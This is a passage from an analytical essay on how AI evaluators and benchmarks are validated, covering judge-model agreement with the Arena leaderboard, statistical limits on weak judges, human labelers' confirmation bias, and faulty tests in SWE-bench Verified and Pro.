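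Atomic timekeeping illustrates why a measure needs an outside check as well as internal agreement. Coordinated Universal Time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, and the clocks that have best matched past averages get the most weight. This weighting alone might only reward clocks for agreeing with one another. Isaac answers that regular checks against the behavior of cesium atoms tie the average to something outside the group. A panel of judge models weighted by past agreement has no equivalent check.

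### Why the methods have to differ

Every test combines the trait it is meant to measure with a method of measuring it, and both affect the scores. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) therefore interpret agreement between tests according to how different their methods are. Agreement shows reliability when the methods are very similar and validity when they are very different, with the distinction being a matter of degree.

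Scores can easily reflect the method of measurement more than the trait being measured. In data from 1934, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Much of the overlap between the two ratings must have come from the rating process, perhaps from how much classmates liked each child. Someone who saw only the 0.74 could have mistaken it for evidence of a general good character.

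Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other traits, even when those use the same method. A test can fail by correlating too strongly with measures of other traits. In a 1936 study, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

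These requirements suggest when an AI evaluator could reasonably overrule its reference. Its results should be stable, agree with those of methods that work differently and don't share its training data, and agree less with tests of other qualities. They should also make other results easier to predict, and there should be an explanation of why the evaluator is right where the reference is wrong. A proof checker comes close to meeting these conditions. If it rejects a proof that mathematicians had accepted, they have good reason to look for a gap, because logic explains why each permitted step is valid. Im's program for spotting forbidden database changes also had a good claim to overrule the judge models. Judge models seldom have this support, and the main evidence for many of them is a single correlation.

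### Benchmarks validated against a leaderboard

The usual source of that correlation is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Because collecting votes is slow and expensive, researchers have built automatic benchmarks and validated them by showing that they rank models in much the same order as the Arena does. *Auto-Arena* (2024), for example, treats the Arena's scores as a "trustworthy indicator" of both human preferences and general capabilities. Votes between pairs of answers do not establish the claim about general capabilities, which is much stronger than the claim about preferences.

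Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe Arena-Hard-Auto, one of the most influential of these benchmarks. They began with 200,000 prompts from the Arena, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo by default, compares the tested model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. The resulting ranking of 20 models correlated 93.2% with the Arena's. The correlation rose to 98.6% when they used Arena votes on harder prompts and adjusted both rankings for style, such as the length and formatting of answers. Testing a model cost about $20.

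This is good evidence that the benchmark could cheaply predict roughly where a model like those 20 would have ranked on the Arena in 2024. It is weaker evidence about what the benchmark measures, because the 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to much weaker ones such as Llama 2, and many tests would put such a group in roughly the right order. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with the Arena's ranking of 23 models. Arena-Hard's correlation with that ranking was 0.905. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.919, for IFEval, which uses simple programs to check whether a model has followed instructions about matters such as format. Voters probably don't mainly value obedience to formatting rules, but better models tend to do better at most things, and this alone can produce a high correlation when the models differ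 widely. To show that a benchmark captures preferences in particular, one would have to show that it matches the Arena better than tests of other qualities do.

New models usually compete with the leaders, where differences are small. For this reason *WildBench* (2024), another automatic benchmark, reports a separate correlation for the top six models. An overall rank correlation can be high even when a benchmark cannot separate close competitors at all. Li and colleagues report that an older benchmark, MT-Bench, had a correlation of 89.9% with the Arena but could confidently separate only 22.6% of model pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard. Small samples add uncertainty. *Auto-Arena* used nine models and reported a correlation about six points higher than Arena-Hard's, but in a list of nine, swapping two models two places apart lowers a perfect correlation by 6.7 points.

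The benchmark and its criterion are also less independent than they look. Arena-Hard's prompts come from the Arena, and *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that these prompts always gave higher correlations with the Arena than those of AlpacaEval, a rival benchmark. They may be better prompts, but some of the advantage could come from the shared source. The correlation also depends on the judge, and fell from 93.2% to 77.0% when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than voters did and Anthropic's lower.

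*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that scores on benchmarks based on preferences between answers correlated with one another but not with scores on benchmarks that have fixed correct answers. People's preferences may be a separate quality from accuracy. But comparing two answers may also reward the same superficial features whether the judge is a person or a model, in which case the correlation partly reflects the method, as with the ratings of courtesy and honesty. The two kinds of benchmark differed in both target and method, so the correlations can't separate these explanations.

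Agreement with the Arena has weakened over time. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that every benchmark of this type they tested correlated less with the Arena than it had at release, probably because the newer models were harder to tell apart. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on the 750 prompts of a later version of Arena-Hard, which saves money by comparing every model with a single baseline, or anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the resulting rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the ranking the same judge produced by comparing every pair of models, so they put about 95% of pairs in the same order. With the Arena's human ranking, the correlation was only 0.48, or about 74% of pairs. Li and colleagues' figure for the original version was 0.80, or 90% of pairs, but they used different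 models and a different judge, so the drop has more than one possible cause.

In Campbell and Fiske's terms, 0.90 is closer to reliability and 0.48 to validity. A team that looked only at the 0.90 would think its shortcut was working well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated that the benchmark is too small to separate close competitors. If one model wins 55% of the comparisons that distinguish it from another, confirming its lead takes about 1,000 to 1,400 prompts, depending on the anchor.

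### The leaderboard's own flaws

When a benchmark disagrees with the Arena, the error may also be in the Arena's ranking. Liu, Liu and Cohan used that ranking because they had no better alternative, but said it was not a true "gold standard." In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million votes and 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ by chance. With a standard error of five points, the highest score would be about ten points too high on average.

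Companies also received very different amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had together received under a third. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. This makes it harder to use Arena-Hard to check the Arena, because a model adapted to the Arena's users would do well on both, and their agreement would not reveal this adaptation.

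The Arena has remained important despite these criticisms. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI lab uses it and that its paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year. In early September 2026, the top ten models on its overall ranking were within about 15 points of one another, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By the usual Elo formula, a model with a 15-point lead wins about 52% of the time. IT之家 also notes that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences rather than testing absolute ability.

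Arena now measures more than preferences. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), the company says it also measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out tasks as agents, and it has released an index of how far AI departs from human values in real use. These additions could supply some of the varied evidence that construct validity requires. But a benchmark validated in 2024 by its correlation with Arena votes has matched only one of the qualities that Arena's creators now consider important.

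### Reviews of benchmark validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on how researchers validate benchmarks. They narrowed 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. A team of 29 experts then reviewed each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

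About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness." About 43% reused data from existing benchmarks, so a flaw in an old benchmark can carry over into a new one. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. About 53% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 35% compared it with other benchmarks of similar qualities, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

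These figures rely on what researchers reported, so some of the benchmarks may be better or worse than their papers indicate. Categorizing the papers also required judgment, and when a second reviewer coded 46 of them, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.52, which is only moderate. An AI model did part of the screening, after Bean and colleagues checked it against human labels on 50 papers. These limitations are unlikely to overturn the main finding that many benchmarks come with little evidence of validity. The 53% figure may even be too high, since it includes papers whose only evidence was an argument that the design suited the purpose.

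*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the psychologists' methods to benchmark scores. It treats a capability as a hidden factor that affects several benchmarks at once. Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, such as MATH and FrontierMath, should then share a signal beyond their individual errors, and the pattern of correlations should separate that signal from other abilities. This improves on comparing every benchmark with one leaderboard, but the quality of the factor is limited by the variety of tests behind it. If all the mathematics benchmarks use short final answers, skill at producing such answers will look like part of the capability.

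### Better, or merely different

The FDA warns that low agreement between a new diagnostic test and its reference can't show whether the new test is better or worse. The same is true of an AI evaluator that is supposed to have outgrown its reference. Of two judge models that each agree with human voters on 74% of comparisons, one might disagree on the rest because it notices factual errors that voters miss, and the other because it prefers the style of its own developer's models. Cronbach and Meehl concede more generally that when two tests correlate less than expected, there is no way to know whether the fault lies in the first test, the second test or the idea of what both measure.

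A measure can also be rejected before anyone learns that it is better than its standard. Psychologists would have thrown out Binet's test if it had not agreed with teachers, and a developer who chooses judges by their agreement with a reference may likewise discard one that is more accurate than the reference. The thermometer avoided this problem because the sense of touch, though crude, happened to be good enough to favor the right kind of instrument.

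Defenders of the third view can reply that a better evaluator and a merely different one should lead to different results elsewhere. If the first judge detects factual errors, the answers it rates higher should contain fewer errors when someone looks up the facts. People came to trust the thermometer in this way, because melting points and gas pressures were more regular when measured with it. They needed additional observations to show this, since comparing the thermometer more carefully with people's sense of heat would not have been enough.

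Whether a measure can outgrow the standard that first validated it depends on the target. Cronbach and Meehl point out that "compulsive rigidity" does not simply mean the impression a person makes on psychiatrists, so a test could in principle measure it better than psychiatrists do. Similarly, accuracy does not simply mean what human labelers judge to be accurate, so an evaluator can become better at assessing it than the people who first labeled its examples. But if the target is which answer users prefer, their votes partly define it. A benchmark could still correct for too few votes or unrepresentative voters, but if its results still differed from users' votes once those problems were fixed, it would be measuring something else.

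## The view that every chain needs fresh ground truth

When a standard was doubtful, Cronbach and Meehl recommended collecting more kinds of evidence. A stricter view holds that agreement within a validation chain proves little unless someone determines the true answer directly for at least some outputs and checks the chain against those answers. Supporters can cite laboratory measurement, where long chains of comparison work very well, and a theorem showing that a weak judge can save little labeling. The main difficulty is that true answers are hard to obtain, and sometimes nobody can supply them.

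### Calibration in the laboratory

A technician checks a factory's scales against a set of weights, a calibration laboratory checks those weights against more accurate ones, and so on up to a primary standard. A national institute derives the primary standard from the definition of the kilogram, without comparing it with any other weight. At every step, someone also states how far off the result could be. Measurement scientists call a result traceable if an unbroken series of such documented steps connects it to the standard.

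If the errors at different steps are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties from each step. Suppose the primary standard contributes 1 unit of uncertainty, the laboratory's weights contribute 2 and the factory's scales contribute 4. The total is √(1 + 4 + 16), or about 4.6 units. This is only slightly more than the scales contribute alone, because each reference is more exact than the instrument it checks. If the errors were all in the same direction, the total could reach 7 units.

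The formula gives the same total whether the references get better or worse along the chain, but the consequences differ. Suppose developers check a judge model with an uncertainty of 1 unit against model-written labels with an uncertainty of 2, which they checked in turn against hurried human ratings with an uncertainty of 4. They can vouch for the judge only to within 4.6 units, even though it may be off by only 1. Replacing it with a perfect judge would lower the figure only to about 4.5. AI developers seldom state an uncertainty for each step, so they can't calculate the total. Scientists in the early days of thermometry also had no better instrument to consult, and they needed decades of cross-checking to make up for it.

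The closest equivalent to a primary standard in AI evaluation is a set of outputs that someone has judged correctly without relying on the chain. Collecting these true labels for every output costs too much, so it matters how useful a small number of them can be.

### How a few true labels correct many cheap verdicts

In its simplest form, prediction-powered inference takes the proxy's average on a large set of outputs and adds the average gap between truth and proxy on a small labeled set. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People label another 200 answers and find 70% of them right, but the judge passes 78% of those same 200. Its pass rate there is eight points too high, so the estimate for the system is 80% minus eight points, or 72%. If both sets are random samples of the same system's answers, this estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, because the judge's expected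 error is the same in both sets and cancels out.

A bad judge still makes the estimate less precise. Let *t* be the true score of an output, *p* the proxy's score and *n* the number of labeled outputs. If the large set is big enough for its sampling error to be negligible, the variance of the estimate is Var(*t* − *p*)/*n*. Using the labels alone would give Var(*t*)/*n*, which may be smaller if the proxy is poor. One can avoid this by multiplying the proxy by a weight λ wherever it appears, which makes the variance

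[Var(*t*) − 2λ Cov(*t*, *p*) + λ² Var(*p*)] / *n*.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(*t*, *p*)/Var(*p*), and substituting that value gives

(1 − *r*²) Var(*t*) / *n*,

where *r* is the correlation between truth and proxy. Using labels alone, one would need *n*/(1 − *r*²) of them to get the same variance. The proxy therefore multiplies the effective sample size by 1/(1 − *r*²).

| Correlation between proxy and truth | What 100 true labels are worth | Labels needed to match 1,000 used alone |
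|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 190 |

The proxy reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction *r*², the square of its correlation with the labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends this rule of thumb for planning studies. Because the correlation is squared, even a respectable correlation may reduce the number only slightly. With Landesberg's judge, which has a correlation of 0.47, 100 labels would give about as much precision as 128 labels without it.

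The same rule applies to comparing two systems, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows for machine translation. The correlation that matters is then between the difference in people's ratings of the two systems' translations of a sentence and the difference in the proxy's scores. The paper suggests choosing proxies by how many human labels they save instead of how well they agree with people. By this standard, even a proxy that tends to score the worse translation higher can be useful, because the labels reveal the tendency and the formula reverses it.

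In theory, the weighted estimate is never worse than one from the labels alone, but evaluators have to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement when a language model's preferences were weakly correlated with people's. It got better results by first identifying the comparisons where the two tended to match. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises starting with a simpler step, using the scores to organize a human sample, for example by having people label some outputs from every part of the score range. Further correction is worthwhile only if it improves the result enough to justify its full cost.

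### The factor-of-two limit

The correlation is limited when a system is better than its judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) considers outputs that are either right or wrong and a judge that passes or fails each one. It proves that *r*² is at most 0.5 if the judge is correct at least half the time but no more often than the system. The judge's verdicts, however many there are, then help no more than doubling the number of true labels would. The paper also proves that no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better with the same data.

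The limit arises because, when wrong answers are rare, a judge that makes as many mistakes as the model can't isolate them. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and its judge makes ten mistakes, the judge at best rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, *r*² is 0.44, and 100 labels are worth 180. If the judge instead makes five false accepts and five false rejects, *r*² falls to 0.20 and the labels are worth 125. If all ten mistakes are false accepts, the judge passes everything and adds no information.

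The condition compares the judge's accuracy with the system's, which is a fair comparison of ability only if judging an output is about as hard as producing it. If judging is much easier, the judge may make fewer mistakes than the system, and the limit rises. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many mistakes could make the labels worth up to four times as much. The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample. Sampling separately from groups of similar questions might save somewhat more labels, but even then the judge rarely more than doubled the labels' value in their experiments. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, they prove the limit only for the weighted estimate described above. The judge need not be an AI model, so the results also cover crowdworkers who are less accurate than the system they grade.

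The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the judge's own answers served as the answer key. The best possible gain was below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model to which the theorem doesn't apply. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4's choices sometimes nearly doubled the value of the experts' labels but never fully doubled it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answer always helped, but the gain stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

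A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any gain. Suppose 95% of a system's outputs are right, and a judge passes 95% of them at random. The judge agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time and its average score is exactly right, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth (*r* = 0). A developer could use the average if they knew it was right, but they would need labels to distinguish this judge from a badly biased one, and the judge's verdicts add nothing to those labels.

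Uncorrected verdicts can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two stronger models answer all of those correctly too. One model is right on 90% of all the questions and the other on 95%. Graded against the judge's answers, the first scores 90% and the second 85%, because the better model disagrees with more of the judge's mistakes. A perfect model would score 80%. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge is correct on 90% of every model's outputs, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only when their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Leading models usually differ by a few points at most.

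The theorem strongly supports the view that a chain needs fresh ground truth, but cheap verdicts can still be useful, because halving the number of expert labels could save a lot of money. The limit applies only to methods that stay unbiased whatever the judge's errors are. A method that assumes those errors follow a stable pattern might do better.

### Labels from older models

Developers often have human labels for older systems, and Jain and colleagues designed their correction to reuse them. Each of their 14 models judged programming feedback from all 14, which gave 196 pass rates. The method searches for the 14 true scores and 28 judge accuracy rates that best fit these pass rates while also matching the existing human labels.

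Without human labels, the method Jain and colleagues tested had a largest error that averaged 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it matched the best voting rule they found, which had a largest error of 2.8 points. With labels for five models, its largest error fell to 1.2 points. The voting rule rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges did, and they needed human labels to choose that threshold. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught it.

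These results are encouraging, but they are an easy test of whether old labels work for new models. The held-out models all came from the same six, and five of those produced valid feedback between 92.8% and 95.4% of the time. A guess of 94% for each of the five would have been within 1.4 points. Only GPT-4, at 86.5%, differed much.

The correction assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, so the two could reasonably share a calibration set. In biology, its *J* was 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Mistral Large, a judge from another company, had a similar gap, at 0.09 and 0.38, which suggests that the gap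 isn't explained by a judge overlooking the mistakes of a related model.

In biology, correcting both models' scores with one model's error rates led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Like other mistakes in the error rates, a mismatch between models does more damage when the judge is weak. In simulations with a large mismatch, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. The paper recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing a calibration set. This is sensible, but it requires labels for the new model, which sharing was supposed to avoid.

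### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Old labels are most risky when a new system is much more capable than its predecessors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions without an answer key. When checking mathematics solutions, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop can't simply reflect the strong model failing on different problems. The pattern held for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas.

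Zhou and colleagues examined individual examples to find out why. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easy to notice. A strong model might overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, producing a neat but wrong solution. The verifiers also tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, which works badly when the problem is too hard for them. In 39.1% of false rejects on hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution.

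The drop greatly reduces how many true labels a judge can save. Suppose both models were right 80% of the time and the verifier accepted 95% of the right answers. Combined with the verifier's verdicts, 100 true labels would be worth 178 true labels alone for the weaker model, but only about 103 for the stronger one.

A more powerful verifier doesn't necessarily help. When Zhou and colleagues also used verifiers to filter solutions, GPT-4o improved the strongest models' results little more than Qwen2.5-7B did. Engels and colleagues estimate that nested oversight succeeds less often for stronger systems, which suggests a similar difficulty. But these verifiers had no answer key, and Gupta and Joshi caution that a similar decline in checkers with one is only a hypothesis.

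A developer therefore can't estimate a verifier's false accept rate from convenient examples of errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the test must use the generating model's own errors. A verifier may catch nearly all artificial errors and still miss the kind that the generating model tends to make, and someone has to identify those errors to collect them.

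Knowing about a bias doesn't remove the need for labels either. Judges often favor long answers, which can be corrected for by adjusting for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this adjustment on machine-written summaries that people had scored for quality. People also tended to score longer summaries higher, and the adjustment lowered the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. It helped on other data where length was unrelated to quality. The judge's preference looks the same in both cases, so telling whether it is a mistake requires human scores.

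### When people supply the labels

Human labels are not always ground truth. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested how well people evaluate an AI model's answers on subjects they don't know. The questions covered surgery and other medical topics, two areas of law, and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

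In one experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then talked to a model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was still below the model's 75%. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

A second experiment was closer to careful labeling. Its 106 participants each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes per question on online research after seeing the model's answer. Although they knew the model was sometimes wrong, the research made them more confident in its answers on average, including the wrong ones. The same happened in a later group that earned $15 per correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims, even if those claims didn't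 settle the question. Half of the participants also received the model's suggestions about what to look up, but these did not improve their accuracy.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers and were about as accurate on average, at 73%. Two of them outperformed all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them. The group is too small to show that people should work without AI. Still, hiding the model's answer seems to have reduced average accuracy little, if at all, and it prevents the model's mistakes from influencing the label directly. A person who reads the model's answer first may be a poor source of ground truth about the model, even if they assist it well.

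This also affects how to interpret earlier successes. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. This combines knowledge well, but it gives people little ability to catch a wrong answer from a model that knows everything they know.

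### Ways to need fewer labels

Weak supervision can sometimes produce a system better than the supervisor. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalization by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The gains were much smaller on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The method assumes that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to show what the task is. It also assumes that the strong model won't learn to imitate its supervisor's mistakes.

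In 2024, Charikar and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the strong model improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor's labels. A developer who validated the strong model by its agreement with those labels would therefore count the improvement as error. Burns and colleagues could tell that GPT-4 had improved because they had the correct answers. Their result suggests that fresh ground truth may matter less for training a system than for checking whether the training worked.

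Another proposal is to have people or models judge critiques of the work, and then critiques of those critiques. This assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the work, and that the same holds at each further level. The experiments with recursive self-critiquing supported the assumption for human judges but not for AI critics.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, make the narrower assumption that checking a specific alleged error is easier than finding one. In their method, a model divides a mathematical solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. A second step classifies each alleged error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. One confirmed serious error is enough to reject a solution, and experts read the solutions that remain.

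On research-level problems, the same model was much better at judging alleged errors than whole solutions. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.90 for alleged errors and 0.68 for whole solutions. Because these are different tasks, the results of the complete method are more informative. With the false reject rate held to about 5%, experts using this method had to read 46% fewer invalid solutions on average than with repeated voting by the model on whole solutions. On a set of competition problems, the model rejected 38% of invalid solutions with voting, 70% with the complete method, and 90% after extra training for the second step. If one in 20 solutions is valid, experts would read about 13 solutions for each valid one they find with voting, seven with the complete method, and three after the extra training.

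This saves experts a lot of time, and the method has also been useful outside benchmarks. Nie and colleagues report that it found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they reviewed, and that it helped resolve three open conjectures whose proofs experts have confirmed. But the method still needs true labels. Nie and colleagues used known solutions to set the rejection threshold in their benchmark tests and to label the extra training data. The method narrows down what experts need to check, but they still decide which of the remaining solutions are valid.

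De Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, goes further, proposing a test that needs no labeled data. The evaluator and a separate checking program both have a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. For each item, the evaluator must produce a similar item that should receive the same label. The program then chooses at random whether to compare the parts of the two items that satisfy each criterion or to check that the rubric gives the same results for both. De Wynter proves that an evaluator that doesn't know how to label the item has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing each round, so it passes three rounds less than 2% of the time.

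In an experiment with strings of zeros and ones, a decision tree passed the test on every item from the task it had learned and on about 5% of items from an unfamiliar task. The language model o3-mini passed on 81% and 28%, respectively. The test can therefore help show whether an evaluator is guessing.

The proof assumes that the correct label follows entirely from the rubric and a rule for combining its criteria. If users write the rubric themselves, as de Wynter notes, the guarantee applies only to the labels that their rubric implies. Suppose a hospital's rubric for medical advice checks that an answer is polite, complete and clearly written, but not that the dose is correct. An evaluator that applies this rubric perfectly will pass every round, yet it will approve an answer that meets these criteria and recommends an overdose.

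## Whether the tests and reference solutions are right

Like the hospital's rubric, the tests in a coding benchmark can omit something that matters or demand something nobody asked for. SWE-bench is a good place to look for both faults because its tests have been repaired and replaced several times, and OpenAI has published much of what the repairs missed. Proof checkers apply their rules far more reliably than test suites do, but someone still has to write the statement to be proved.

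### Three rounds of repair

In 2023, SWE-bench took its tests from merged code changes, and some of those tests rejected correct fixes. Some issue descriptions could reasonably be read in several ways, and the tests covered only one. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers judging each one independently. OpenAI kept 500 for a new version called SWE-bench Verified.

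OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports what that review missed. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the problem description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

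One of the strict tests belongs to a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue asks for type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds) to appear in the diagrams that pylint draws. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a working fix that calls its function something else fails at the import, before any of its behavior is tested. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks like this from the original benchmark, but this one got past their filter and then past three reviewers.

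A task from the mathematics library sympy has the other common fault, in that its tests check for fixes the task description doesn't mention. The function nthroot_mod finds numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, it misses zero as an answer when that remainder is zero. The original code change fixed this issue and two others, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only the missing zero. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. The tests and reference solution are correct, but the benchmark caused the fault by pairing them with only one of the three issues.

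The share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark must be much lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. But 59.4% of the 138 it chose is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

That ceiling isn't strict, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently helped by memorized details of the original projects. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points the best score had gained in the previous six months. A few dozen faulty problems could therefore easily decide which model appears to lead.

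OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Its main evidence for Pro was that models had memorized less of it, which does not show whether the tests are fair. OpenAI later audited Pro too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation without naming a replacement, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The announcement is undated but came out after mid-June 2026. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark by then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

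Pro had the same kinds of faults as its predecessors. In a task from the OpenLibrary project, the description specifies a single space, but the hidden test requires two. OpenAI's explanation is that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion, and not to define what every acceptable solution must do. This would apply to Pro as well as its predecessors, since they all drew on merged changes.

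### What the audits were likely to miss

Both audits used models' attempts to choose which tasks to examine closely. This is an efficient way to find false rejects, because if a capable model keeps failing a task, one of its attempts may be a correct solution that the reviewers hadn't thought of. Tests that check too little let more attempts through, so models tend to succeed and the task appears sound. The 362 problems that OpenAI left out of the first audit could include many such tasks. The 16% figure is therefore a minimum for faults of all kinds and is very little help in estimating false accepts.

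For Pro, an automatic filter looked at the instructions, tests and attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers judged each task, looking at the description, tests and reference solution before the filter's analysis. The first review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the second identified 249, or 34.1%.

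The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) for the agents. OpenAI regards the agents' labels as conservative. If so, the agents were cautious about flagging the kind of fault that a search through failed attempts was already likely to miss.

Neither route examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures leave out any faults in them. The remedy is to check at least a random sample, as with the patients on whom the FDA's two tests agreed. If five out of 50 sampled tasks were broken, the estimated share of broken tasks in the whole benchmark would rise by about six percentage points.

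*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent review of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, mostly because the issues are ambiguous or the tests require details such as exact class names. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but OpenAI also counted tests that are too lenient. The second opinion is useful because OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

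### Wrong programs that pass

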